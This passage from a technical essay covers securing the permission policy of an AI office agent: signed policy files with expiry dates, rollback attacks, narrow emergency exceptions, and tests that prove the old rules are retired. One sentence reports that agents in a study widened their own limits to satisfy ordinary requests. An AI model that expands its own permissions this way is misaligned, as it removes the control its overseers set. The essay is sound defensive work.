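The expiry date limits how long an attacker can keep the engine on an old file by blocking new ones. Once the file expires, the engine has to stop or switch to a stricter emergency policy, such as one that allows reading documents but not sending anything. Short expiry dates would mean signing the whole policy every day, so TUF uses a small timestamp file that the operator renews often. The timestamp file points to a snapshot, which lists the current version of the other signed files. If a policy is split into several files, the snapshot stops an attacker from combining today's permissions with last year's prohibitions.

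A new server, or one restored from a backup, may not have the latest value of $N$, so the company can build a minimum number into the software and have each server fetch the current timestamp file before it handles requests. A thief with the signing key could publish a file with an enormous number, after which the engine would reject everything the company sent. TUF recovers by replacing the stolen keys and having clients delete the numbers associated with them. The keys that authorise the replacement should therefore be kept offline, and TUF can require several people to sign.

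Reissuing version 1 also restores its dangers. File 43 lets everyone email outsiders, including an attacker who has been waiting for the rollback. An attacker may be able to cause the rollback, for example by overloading the staff directory until version 2 stops working and the company abandons it. This is an inference, but it is a reason to prepare the rollback file in advance. That file should keep the most important prohibitions, relax only what is likely to break, and expire within a day or two.

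Android phones raise their stored counter only after a new system has started successfully. A policy engine could similarly wait an hour before raising $N$, which would let the company quickly restore the old rules without a new signature, but an attacker could also restore them during that hour. If the company can sign a file in a few minutes, it gains little from the delay.

The company should put back only the rules, not the program that reads them, because an older version of the program may lack the counter or ignore prohibitions in the new format.

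### Emergency exceptions

If only one tool still needs the old rules, an exception should cover only that tool. If $P_2$ is the set of actions that version 2 permits and $X$ is the set that the exception adds, the effective policy is $P_2 \cup X$. Restoring version 1 for everyone would make it $P_2 \cup P_1$, which is usually far larger.

Suppose the payroll bureau's address fails the new check on the day salaries are due. An exception could let one tool send one named file to that address until six o'clock on Friday. It should record who requested it, who approved it and why. The policy engine must enforce the deadline, since a calendar reminder is easy to ignore.

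Microsoft's reprieve for basic authentication had most of these features. Customers could request it once for each protocol, it ended for everybody at the end of 2022, and Microsoft then withdrew the tool that granted it. Only 0.05% of customers asked for an extension, so the general shutdown could go ahead with few exceptions. The deadline for Azure AD Graph's extended access was less firm. Access was due to end on June 30, 2025, but Microsoft extended it three days before then. Customers who had rushed to finish gained nothing over those who hadn't, and may take the next deadline less seriously.

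The process for granting exceptions is another route to the old rules, so it belongs in the inventory. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account can request an exception. The company can require a second person's approval and alert the security team whenever an exception begins. The agent shouldn't be able to grant exceptions, given that Hossain and Mahmud's agents widened their own limits to satisfy ordinary requests. For emergencies at night, on-call staff could approve a narrow exception that lasts a few hours. A longer one would need a manager's approval in the morning.

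If the same tool needs a third exception, the company should either fix the tool or change version 2, because repeated renewals would keep the old rule in force without anyone deciding to keep it.

### When the migration is finished

The absence of old traffic is a poor test of whether the migration is complete. Attackers kept trying Microsoft's old mail protocols after they were closed, so attempts may never reach zero. A log with no old requests doesn't prove that the old path is closed either, as Logjam showed. The company should check what the system would do with an old request.

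| Criterion | Evidence for the office agent |
|---|---|
| The system never applies the old rules | Probes through every route in the inventory fail, and each matching log entry names version 2 |
| Somebody can explain the remaining attempts | The company has traced each refused sender to an abandoned tool or treats it as a possible attack |
| No setting brings the old rules back | The deployed software no longer contains version 1, the shim or the old parser |
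| Old credentials and approvals are useless | Every service refuses a sample of them |
| A restored server stays on the new rules | The team restores the oldest backup it keeps, and the engine rejects the policy file inside |
| No exception is in force | The list is empty, and the last exception failed when someone tried it after its deadline |
| New projects can't revive the dependency | Templates, examples and library defaults all use version 2 |

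The backup test is easy to forget. AWS customers launch new servers from saved images and templates, and an image or template that still permits version 1 of the metadata service can reintroduce it long after somebody has fixed the running servers. An old image of the office agent's policy server could likewise bring back the old rules.

The company doesn't have to wait a full year in case an annual job still uses version 1. Once the old rules are gone, that job will fail safely and its owner can repair it. But somebody should be responsible for these failures, or the first person to encounter one may try to reinstall the shim.

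If a supplier can't upgrade, the migration isn't finished for that route. The company can close the other old routes, limit what the supplier's route can do, and keep it on the list with an owner and a date. The same applies to an old model that stays in service for one application.

The company can retire version 1 and still keep a copy in an archive that no policy engine can load. Auditors may need the text to understand why the agent sent a particular email last year. The company can also leave an alert running for any decision that names version 1.
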